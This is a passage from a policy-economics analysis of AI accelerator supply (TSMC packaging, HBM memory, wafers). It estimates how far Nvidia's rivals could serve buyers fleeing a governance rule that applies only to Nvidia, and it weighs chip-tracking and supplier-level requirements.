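| 3-nanometre logic wafers | 165,000 | 380,000 | 9% |

AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would need to grow by about a third to replace a fifth of Nvidia's accelerators, if processors and network chips are excluded. The simpler calculation, which includes those chips, gives a quarter.

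A fifth of Nvidia's HBM is 491 million gigabytes, or 12.5% of the memory in all the accelerators that Chan and colleagues list. Memory makers might supply rivals with another 1% of that total, or 39 million gigabytes, through better yields. That would be enough to serve 8% of the departing buyers if Nvidia released nothing. If Nvidia released half of the 491 million gigabytes (r = 0.5), rivals could serve 58%. Both percentages are lower than those for packaging, so memory sets the limit.

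The result is worse if the departing buyers want AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, which has 1.5 times as much HBM as a Rubin. Even if Nvidia gave up all the memory meant for the cancelled Rubins and AMD also got the extra 1%, AMD could serve only 72% of the buyers. If Nvidia gave up half of that memory (r = 1/2), AMD could serve 39%.

Logic wafers are an even tighter limit in 2026, because three-quarters of Nvidia's are for Blackwell and Hopper chips, which don't use the 3-nanometre process. If buyers cancelled a fifth of their orders for every Nvidia model, TSMC would have about 33,000 3-nanometre wafers to reassign. Rivals use roughly one 3-nanometre wafer for each CoWoS wafer, so they would need about 147,000 to serve all the departing buyers. If rivals also got 22,000 wafers from phone makers, a twentieth of what phone makers use, they could serve 15% of those buyers if r were zero,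 26% if it were one half and 37% if it were one. TSMC could ease the shortage by converting older production lines, and the mismatch should shrink in 2027 as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

AMD also needs a TSMC process called SoIC, which stacks dies on top of one another. Chan and colleagues report that qualifying SoIC equipment takes roughly six months or more, longer than for CoWoS. In May they expected AMD's use of SoIC to grow from 42,000 wafers in 2026 to 60,000 in 2027. That is much slower than the forecast growth in AMD's accelerator packaging, but the two figures are hard to compare because some of AMD's SoIC wafers go into processors and gaming chips. Even if AMD took over Nvidia's packaging lines, it might still have to wait for SoIC capacity.

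### Why r depends on how many buyers leave

The value of r depends on how much demand leaves Nvidia. Nvidia would sell to its waiting customers before it gave up any packaging capacity, and its unfilled orders for 2027 could amount to about 300,000 CoWoS wafers. If the customers who left had needed fewer wafers than that, Nvidia would release none.

If Q is Nvidia's unfilled demand and c is the fraction of released capacity that rivals can convert in time, then

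r = c × (D − Q) / D when D is larger than Q, and zero otherwise.

The table uses 2027 figures, with Q at 300,000, c at one half and G at 30,000.

| Share of Nvidia's 2027 demand that leaves | D, in wafers | Capacity released | Departing buyers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 120,000 | 0 | 25% |
| A fifth | 240,000 | 0 | 13% |
| A quarter | 300,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Half | 600,000 | 300,000 | 30% |

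If a small group of buyers leaves Nvidia, rivals can serve a quarter of them from new capacity alone. As the group grows, that capacity is spread over more buyers, and the share falls until Nvidia runs out of waiting customers. After that, each cancellation releases a wafer. Rivals therefore serve the smallest share when a moderate number of buyers leave. If customers have inflated their orders and Q is really zero, r equals c, and rivals could serve 63% of the buyers in the second row.

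These buyers would lose less by leaving Nvidia than the low percentages suggest, because Nvidia could fill only about three-quarters of its orders anyway.

### Why prices rise when output cannot

If r and G were both zero, rivals would have the same number of chips to sell and 26% more demand for them. Economists have studied what happens next in other industries. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar (2020), in *Convex Supply Curves*, model a firm that has to choose its capacity before it knows how much customers will want. Up to that capacity, each unit costs the same to make. The firm's price is

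p = θ / (θ − 1) × (m + ρ)

where m is the cost of one more unit and θ measures how easily buyers can switch to another supplier. The last term, ρ, is zero while the firm has room to spare. Once it is full, ρ rises until customers want only as much as the firm can make. All further demand then goes into the price.

In this model, if a firm is already at full capacity and other firms' prices stay the same, a 26% rise in demand for its product raises its price by a factor of 1.26 to the power 1/θ. The price rises by 8% if θ is 3, and by 17% if θ is 1.5, which means buyers find it harder to switch. Nobody knows the right value for accelerators, but the more of AMD's existing customers would accept Nvidia's chips instead, the less AMD's price has to rise before some of them switch.

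Those exchanges, which the simple model ignores, would let some buyers leave Nvidia without any increase in rivals' output. If rivals' customers swapped 5% of the chips made from the rivals' 604,000 wafers for Nvidia's, that would free about 30,000 wafers' worth, the same as the assumed G. Few customers may agree to swap, because OpenAI and Meta, for example, earn AMD shares by taking delivery of AMD's accelerators.

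Most of the higher price would probably go to AMD, Google and the companies that rent out their chips, rather than to TSMC, which avoids large, sudden price increases. AMD could use the money to bid for memory, but not to get ahead of other customers at TSMC, which doesn't sell its capacity to the highest bidder.

Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar tested their theory on American manufacturing industries between 1972 and 2011, using official data on each industry's capacity utilization. When demand rose, industries running close to capacity raised prices six times as much as industries with plenty of spare capacity, and increased output half as much. For the busiest industries, each 1% increase in output came with a price rise of 0.41% to 0.61%, a supply elasticity of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

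Memory supply looks far less responsive than that, with an implied elasticity of about 0.09 for DRAM in the year to mid-2026. The comparison is rough, since Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar isolated changes in demand and the DRAM figure does not. But a busy industry in their data usually still has some factories with room to grow, whereas memory makers run at roughly 95% of capacity in a boom, according to SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania*, so full use would add only about 5%. In a bad slump they run at as little as 50% and could double their output without building anything.

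### Both elasticities applied to accelerators

Rivals would have to make 26% more chips to serve all the departing buyers if no capacity were released. If their prices rose by 17%, that would require a supply elasticity of about 1.5. An additional 30,000 wafers would raise output by only 5%, which implies an elasticity of 0.3 for the same price rise. In the first six months, the elasticity would be close to zero.

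The elasticity of substitution measures the change in the mix of chips that buyers end up with. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers dislike Nvidia's governance features as much as a 20% price increase, and that a fifth of them want to leave as a result. Using the 2026 wafer figures, rivals start with 0.77 wafers for each one of Nvidia's.

| r | Rivals' wafers | Nvidia's wafers | Change in the ratio | Elasticity of substitution |
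|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 634,000 | 780,000 | +5% | 0.25 |
| ½ | 712,000 | 702,000 | +31% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 760,000 | 624,000 | +57% | 2.9 |

The buyers' preferences are the same in every row. In the first row, most of the buyers who wanted to leave had no other supplier to switch to, so an economist who observed that row could easily conclude, wrongly, that buyers hardly minded the governance features. Sales figures from a shortage are therefore poor evidence of how many buyers would switch if they could.

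Both elasticities should be higher over several years, because companies will have time for changes that take longer than a year. TSMC can build packaging plants, memory makers can equip new clean rooms, and designers can adapt their packages. Buyers can also rewrite software and wait for their existing Nvidia chips to wear out.

International trade shows the same pattern. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) estimates that the elasticity of imports to tariff changes is −0.76 in the short run, about 38% of the long-run value of about −2, and that full adjustment takes seven to ten years. It concludes that exporters' costs rise steeply when they adjust quickly. Accelerator supply might adjust faster, since designers replace their chips every year or two, but they also have to wait for suppliers whose output is sold out, which most exporters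 in the study did not.

### Has anyone measured these elasticities?

No one appears to have published a measurement of either elasticity for AI accelerators, CoWoS packaging or HBM. HBM and CoWoS have been important for only a few years, and most of the prices are in private contracts. The existing estimates measure something else.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing power. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 when the calculation uses the amount of computing, and −0.10, or effectively zero, when it uses the number of large experiments a company could run. Neither number measures how easily a TPU could replace an Nvidia GPU.

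*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes that a 10% increase in the price of AI computing reduces use by 2% to 7% (a price elasticity of demand between −0.2 and −0.7). The range is an assumption for a model of energy use, based on studies of internet services. If it is roughly right, higher prices would do little to shorten the queue for chips.

Research on older memory chips is more relevant. *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (2009) uses quarterly data from DRAM makers to estimate how much their costs fall with experience, allowing for the sales that new generations of chips take from old ones. The Chip Insider's *DRAM Bubbles* (2010) describes the DRAM market as "highly price inelastic", so extra capacity in a weak market makes prices collapse. That gives memory makers good reason to be cautious when customers ask for new factories.

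The DRAM shortage of 2017 gives a rough idea of how output responds to price. Evertiq reported that the price per gigabit rose by 47% in the year to January 2018, while the volume of memory that makers shipped was on average 13% higher than a year earlier. Shipments therefore rose by about 0.28% for each 1% rise in price. Even that overstates the response, because the three big makers had expected growth of about 20% and so shipped less than planned despite much higher prices.

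Switching suppliers was slow even for simpler chips. In the late 1990s, American trade officials investigated imports of SRAM, which computer makers then bought as separate chips. According to USITC's *Static Random Access Memory*, several companies told the officials that a buyer could not switch suppliers quickly because it first had to test the new supplier's samples in its own equipment. HBM takes much longer to qualify than a chip that a buyer can plug into a test board.

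### How fast has the mix of chips changed before?

Without measured elasticities, the best evidence is how quickly customers' shares of packaging have changed. Morgan Stanley has forecast 2026 demand several times.

| When Morgan Stanley made the forecast | Nvidia's 2026 wafers | Everyone else's | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 595,000 | about 405,000 | 60% |
| May 2026 | 875,000 | 604,000 | 59% |
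| Mid-2026 | 780,000 | 604,000 | 56% |

The first row comes from SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). In the ten months to May, the wafer forecasts for Nvidia and for everyone else both rose by about half. The industry found room for many more wafers at fairly short notice, but Nvidia's expected share stayed about the same.

After May, Morgan Stanley cut its forecast for Nvidia by 95,000 wafers and did not raise its forecast for any other company. If Nvidia gave up that capacity, r was zero. That reading may be wrong, because the bank was forecasting demand, and TSMC may never have had the capacity to package those wafers. Either way, the revision is not evidence that rivals quickly take up capacity that Nvidia gives up.

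Forecasts for 2027 show a larger shift, from Nvidia to AMD. But much of AMD's gain is in server processors, so it helps to exclude those, along with as many of Nvidia's processors and network chips as possible.

| CoWoS wafers, after removals | 2026 | Share | 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 630,000 | 53% | 890,000–1,040,000 | 42–46% |
| AMD | 80,000 | 7% | 260,000 | about 12% |
| All others | 474,000 | 40% | 952,000 | 42–45% |

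The range for Nvidia reflects uncertainty about how many wafers its Vera processors will need. 华尔街见闻 reports a forecast of 5.75 million processors, apparently for 2027, and says only that they will need more than 100,000 wafers. They would need 250,000 at the 23 processors per wafer that Chan and colleagues assume. The 2026 column uses the May estimates of Nvidia's processors and network chips, and the 2027 column is based on the assumption that network chips need no more wafers than in 2026. The last row still includes some network chips because the forecast does not separate them.

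Nvidia's share of accelerator packaging therefore falls by 7 to 11 points in a year, and AMD gains 5 or 6 points instead of the 11 it gains when processors are included. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 wafers is 11% of the whole market, so losing a fifth of its buyers would shift about as much of the market as Morgan Stanley already expects to shift in a year, and would have to come on top of that.

The planned shift depends on two conditions that a sudden departure would lack. Rivals have prepared for it, in some cases for years, and total capacity is growing fast enough for them to gain share while Nvidia also grows. The rivals' combined demand for wafers is forecast to more than double, so they could plausibly absorb a fifth of Nvidia's buyers with a year or two of warning. However, TSMC looks unable to supply all of the forecast demand.

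### From six months to three years

The ranges below assume that a fifth of Nvidia's buyers decide to leave in December 2026. Those buyers account for 240,000 CoWoS wafers a year at Nvidia's forecast 2027 demand, and 12.5% of the HBM in accelerators. For simplicity, both amounts stay the same in later years. Everything in the second, third and fourth columns is an assumption.

| Period | r | Extra packaging for rivals, in wafers | Extra HBM for rivals, as a share of world supply | Served, by packaging | Served, by memory |
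|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 0–0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| First 12 months | 0–0.4 | 0–30,000 | 0–1% | 0–53% | 0–48% |
| Second year (to December 2028) | 0.1–0.6 | 30,000–200,000 | 1–4% | 23–100% | 18–92% |
| Third year (to December 2029) | 0.3–0.9 | 60,000–300,000 | 3–8% | 55–100% | 54–100% |

Production time alone keeps r low at first. An accelerator ships about four months after TSMC makes its logic dies. If Nvidia gave up all the departing buyers' capacity on the first day and rivals could use every wafer, their extra chips would ship in only two of the first six months. Unless rivals had spare dies waiting, r could be at most about a third over those six months and two-thirds over the whole year. The assumed values are lower because Nvidia would not release everything at once, and rivals would have to qualify memory and adapt packaging lines. New packaging machines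 would arrive too late to help in the first six months.

The first-year result is likely to be near the bottom of its range, plausibly below 15%. Nvidia's queue of customers suggests that r is close to zero, and the memory makers have little left to sell. The result could be much higher if AI spending fell and Nvidia's queue disappeared.

Rivals could get more memory and packaging from 2028. Part of that year's HBM is still open to negotiation, and AMD's newest accelerators use the same CoWoS variant as Nvidia's, so TSMC could switch production lines between the two companies' chips without converting the lines. TSMC might also reach the higher capacity that some suppliers hope for at the end of 2027, which is at least 40,000 wafers a month above the reported target. An extra 40,000 a month would add 480,000 wafers over a year, and rivals would get about 210,000 of them if they kept their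 2026 share.

TSMC might instead respond to weaker orders from Nvidia by building less CoWoS capacity. In 2025, DIGITIMES linked weakening Nvidia orders to slower growth in that capacity. AMD cannot take over lines that TSMC never builds, which is one reason the low value of r is still only 0.3 in the third year.

Entirely new factories cannot add to the memory supply in this period. A memory factory takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. If Samsung began one in December 2026, it would reach that output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Any extra HBM before then has to come from higher yields, newer manufacturing processes, lines that now make ordinary DRAM, or factory buildings already under construction. SK Hynix plans to equip its new buildings in stages,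 so it could install machines sooner if customers paid enough.

Because memory gives the lower result in every period, the effect of each assumption is easiest to see there:

| Period | Points added by moving r from its low to its high value | Points added by moving extra HBM from its low to its high value |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 40 | 8 |
| Second year | 50 | 24 |
| Third year | 60 | 40 |

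Throughout the period, r matters most, although new memory supply becomes more important each year. In the first two years, Nvidia's order book and its right to cancel supply contracts would therefore affect rivals more than somewhat faster expansion by TSMC or the memory makers. By the third year, a memory maker equipping a clean room early could matter almost as much as Nvidia giving up its supply.

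## What does limited supply mean for a rule that binds only Nvidia?

Suppose the United States required governance features on Nvidia's accelerators from 2027 and on everyone else's from 2029. Buyers who disliked the features might want to switch to a rival before 2029, but the shortage of packaging and memory would stop most of them. If a fifth of Nvidia's buyers tried to leave, rivals could probably serve fewer than 15% of them in the first year, or 3% of all Nvidia's buyers. Nvidia would keep selling every accelerator it could make, with the features, while the government extended the rule to AMD, Google and other designers.

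Nvidia already seems to be using the shortage this way. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates them any GPUs. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre runs late. A supplier with unsold stock would struggle to impose these terms. Nvidia has not published them and declined to comment on them.

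But a shortage that limits most buyers may not limit a particular one, and some governance rules target only a few buyers.

### How buyers could swap chips

Suppose Nvidia makes 80 accelerators a year, its rivals make 20, and nobody can make more. One AI laboratory buys 20 of the 100 and strongly objects to the governance features. The other buyers take the remaining 80 and don't mind the features.

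| | Laboratory's Nvidia chips | Laboratory's rival chips | Others' Nvidia chips | Others' rival chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| After the rule | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The laboratory outbids the other buyers for 16 rival chips, and they buy the 16 Nvidia chips it no longer wants. Nvidia still sells 80 chips and its rivals still sell 20, so an official who looked only at sales would see no change and could truthfully report that 80% of new chips had the features. But the share of the laboratory's own chips with the features has fallen from 80% to zero.

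The shortage still limits how many buyers can switch to rival chips. If buyers who object to the required features wanted 40 chips, at least half would have to come from Nvidia. But the rival chips would go to the buyers willing to pay the most to avoid those features, and they may be the buyers the rule was meant for.

There are plenty of chips to bid for. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and that their leading AI laboratories may use less than half of it. The rest serves cloud customers and the companies' other products.

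### One training run against a year of TPUs

A laboratory that wanted to escape a rule on training would need enough rival chips for at least one large training run. The largest known run as of July 2026 was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), which took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips needed is

chips = operations / (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

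An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that rate, training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a similar answer. It found that a Microsoft site in Atlanta, which then had the computing power of roughly 370,000 H100s, could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. That is about as much computing as Grok 4 took, in less than a third of the 100 days assumed above.

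Rivals' output is easiest to compare in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a TPU v7 as about 2.3 H100s but warns that real performance can differ from the specifications. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom would ship the equivalent of 8 million H100s a year.

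Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that trend continues, a leading run in December 2026 would use about ten times as much computing as Grok 4 did.

| Training run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | TPUs | Share of a year's TPU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 145,000 | 58,000 | 2% |
| Ten times larger | 1.45 million | 580,000 | 18% |

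A laboratory could therefore do the larger run with less than a fifth of one rival's yearly output. AMD would have less capacity to spare. By AMD's specifications, one MI455X matches roughly ten H100s, so the run would need about 145,000 MI455Xs, a tenth to a seventh of what AMD might supply in 2027.

A 20% premium would not deter a leading developer. It would add $2.9 billion to the cost of 580,000 TPUs, at an assumed $25,000 each. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

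If current trends continue, though, escaping the rule will become harder. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold, so one run's share of the supply doubles each year. Developers may not keep scaling up their runs that fast. A single very large run would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and OpenAI also needs those GPUs to serve its users and run experiments.

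Moving a whole laboratory off Nvidia's chips would be much harder than moving one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing in each of the previous two years. If OpenAI quadrupled it again in 2026, replacing all of it would take nearly a full year of TPU output. OpenAI would more likely move only its training and keep answering users' questions on Nvidia's chips.

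That would still defeat a rule about training. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should aim to control training because training is far easier to control than use. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few.

How much the shortage matters depends on what the rule requires. A location check gives an American laboratory little reason to pay extra for TPUs, and the foreign neoclouds most likely to object to one could not outbid OpenAI, so the shortage offers real protection against buyers switching from Nvidia. But a cap on the size of training runs, or the operating licence that Foster plans to propose, could most affect the richest buyers, whom the shortage restrains least.

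### Laboratories with rival chips already

Some of them would not have to outbid anyone. Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of chips next year and another 10 the year after, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would provide about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for three of the larger runs at once, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

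OpenAI has its own accelerator and expects more than 5 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom in fiscal 2028. A rule that binds only Nvidia would not apply to those chips. Of the leading American developers, SpaceXAI depends most on Nvidia, and under such a rule it might have to bid for other companies' chips.

### Renting instead of buying

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, so they could switch away from Nvidia by renting other chips, without waiting for TSMC to package more. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on Trainium chips and serves Anthropic, had the computing power of 690,000 H100s in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. It could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks. The 50,000 AMD accelerators that Oracle ordered would add the equivalent of roughly another 500,000 H100s, based on AMD's specifications.

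Renting also lets a buyer use chips from earlier years. If rivals' sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, like the whole market's, all the chips they sold before this year have about two-thirds as much computing power as the chips they sell this year. Buyers could also avoid the rule by using Nvidia's older GPUs. If the government required a feature built into the silicon, every GPU sold before the rule would lack it.

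Most of these fleets already have tenants, many on multi-year contracts, so renting usually means another swap. Even competitors do this. Google supplies TPUs to Anthropic and also rents capacity from SpaceX, whose large data centres use Nvidia GPUs. Google and Anthropic did this because they were short of computing, not to avoid a governance rule, but the result looks much like the second row of the table of swaps.

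Governments can regulate the use of rented chips through the companies that operate them. Faisal reports that the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

A similar approach could work for training rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by readiness, and counts cloud companies' billing records among those governments could use today. The records show which accelerators a customer used and for how long, whoever designed them. A customer could still hide a large training run by splitting it among several cloud companies, unless those companies compared records.

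### What early notice changes

The estimate that rivals could serve under 15% of departing buyers assumes that those buyers decide to leave in December 2026 and start from nothing. Legislation usually gives more warning. If the Chip Security Act became law this month, its requirement could start as late as 31 months after the bill's introduction in Congress. A custom accelerator takes 24 to 42 months. That bill covers every designer, so buyers couldn't avoid the requirement by switching to a new chip, but a bill aimed only at Nvidia could give them just as long to prepare.

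Agencies can move faster. The remote-access rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department announced it, but data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

Companies could also stockpile Nvidia GPUs that lack the new features before the rule takes effect, just as Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips if they expect a ban on advanced AI development. The shortage helps the government here, because Nvidia decides who gets its chips and a laboratory cannot simply double its order. The laboratory could, however, pay other customers for an earlier place in the queue.

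Suppliers would use the time as well, if they expected the extra demand to last. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are working with Broadcom to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion covers 1 gigawatt, so the whole plan would cost about $700 billion at that rate. Investors are putting up this money even though no governance rule pushes buyers away from Nvidia. If a rule gave rivals a lasting advantage, they could offer memory makers and packagers longer contracts and larger deposits.

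Exempt chip designers would have much less to offer suppliers if their exemption had an end date. A memory factory that opened in 2029 would gain nothing from an exemption for AMD that expired that year. An open-ended exemption gives suppliers a reason to add capacity for the exempt companies, so a government that starts with Nvidia would do well to use the same law to set a date when the rule will bind the other designers.

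The shortage will probably hold back Nvidia's rivals for only a year or two. That could be long enough to put location checks in place under a rule that binds only Nvidia, since its customers already use Fleet Intelligence, but it is far too short for stricter mechanisms such as a meter on each chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If Nvidia alone began that work now, its rivals would have about five and a half to eight years to expand before most of the world's Nvidia chips had meters.

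### Would mandates damage trust in American chips?

Opponents of mandates worry more about those later years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, argues that a location mechanism would give hackers a new way into hospitals, power grids and military systems that use the same chips. If Congress later added a way to disable smuggled chips, an attacker might learn to use it on legitimate ones. The group also expects the extra components to reduce performance somewhat. It concludes that other countries might turn to alternative suppliers, including Chinese ones.

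Its main precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency designed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen. Officials repeatedly said it was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the government's access system. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

Supporters reply that the current system has failed to stop smuggling. At Huang's Senate hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript. Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier export bill and now said it was in favour.

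Nvidia now backs efforts to write the remote-access rules into law, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article cites Bloomberg, which described the overhaul as a shift from the company's earlier opposition. Nvidia announced the change the day before Huang faced Congress, so it may reflect political pressure more than a new view of what customers will accept.

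The Clipper comparison is weaker for accelerators than for phones. People who distrusted Clipper could use encryption software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, but a neocloud that distrusts American accelerators would find few exported Huawei chips to buy. The predicted loss of customers would therefore come slowly, if at all. The security objection doesn't depend on customers leaving, though, because if a required feature had a serious flaw, buyers with no alternative would be stuck with it.

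Gomes (2026) agrees with part of the objection. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues, mainly about AI models, that restrictions push demand towards smugglers and providers outside Western rules unless people have a legal, supervised alternative. But Gomes recommends security features in chips as part of the solution. On this view, a governed chip that customers can easily buy and use is less likely to drive them away than a ban is.

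### Requirements on TSMC and the memory makers

A government could discourage most switching from Nvidia to its rivals by placing requirements on the suppliers they share. If TSMC could package only accelerators with the required features, an AI laboratory could not avoid those features by switching from Nvidia GPUs to new TPUs packaged there.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes that, under an international agreement on AI, inspectors track every new AI chip from the wafer factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and that factories they cannot track stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible because so few companies make the wafers, the memory and the packages.

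Each supplier would catch a different set of chips:

| Requirement on | Accelerators it would reach | Accelerators it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's packaging | Most from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | TPUs packaged by Intel; chips that ASE or Amkor packages; Cerebras; Qualcomm; Huawei |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron's HBM | Nearly all with HBM, wherever packaged | Cerebras; Qualcomm; Groq's LPU; Huawei chips with Chinese HBM |
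| TSMC's wafers | Nearly all of the above, including Cerebras | Chips made by Samsung or Intel; Huawei |

A rule on HBM would apply more widely than one on packaging. A rule on both HBM and TSMC's wafers would cover almost all AI chips made outside China, except for small numbers of specialized ones.

TSMC knows how many accelerators it packages and for which designer, so inspectors could compare its count with the number that data centres register. If TSMC packaged a million and data centres registered 970,000, inspectors would know that the other 30,000 were still in transit, in storage or missing. But neither TSMC nor SK Hynix can see what a customer later does with a chip, so a limit on training would still need checks at the data centre. A new rule at the factory also would not affect the accelerators that companies already rent out.

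The United States has enforced restrictions through shared suppliers before. It stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and Samsung from selling HBM to China, although both companies are foreign. Huawei got around the TSMC ban through an intermediary, so a supplier also has to know who its customers really are. Requiring features on every customer's chips would be a much larger demand on Taiwan and South Korea than refusing to serve one country. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may be harder to overcome than the technical problems.

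### How the concentration could end

All these options depend on a few companies making nearly everything. Ansari calls this a "concentration dependency" and warns that it may be gone before mechanisms that take years to develop are ready. China is investing heavily to make its own chips, and Ansari finds that experts disagree about how far behind it is. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the other country's innovation.

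Barnett is less worried about new factories than about chips that companies have already sold, which are much harder to find. A way to make AI chips without huge factories would end the concentration of chip production, but Barnett doubts this will happen soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that secret factories won't be able to make leading AI chips for some years. Such factories would become a concern if developers learned to build dangerous systems with much less computing, because simpler chips from smaller factories might then be enough.

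Packaging is likely to become less concentrated well before any of that, as Intel, ASE and Amkor expand. HBM should stay concentrated for longer, since the same three companies are building nearly all the new memory factories outside China. A rule on TSMC's packaging written in 2027 might miss millions of accelerators a year later, while a rule on HBM would still reach most of them.
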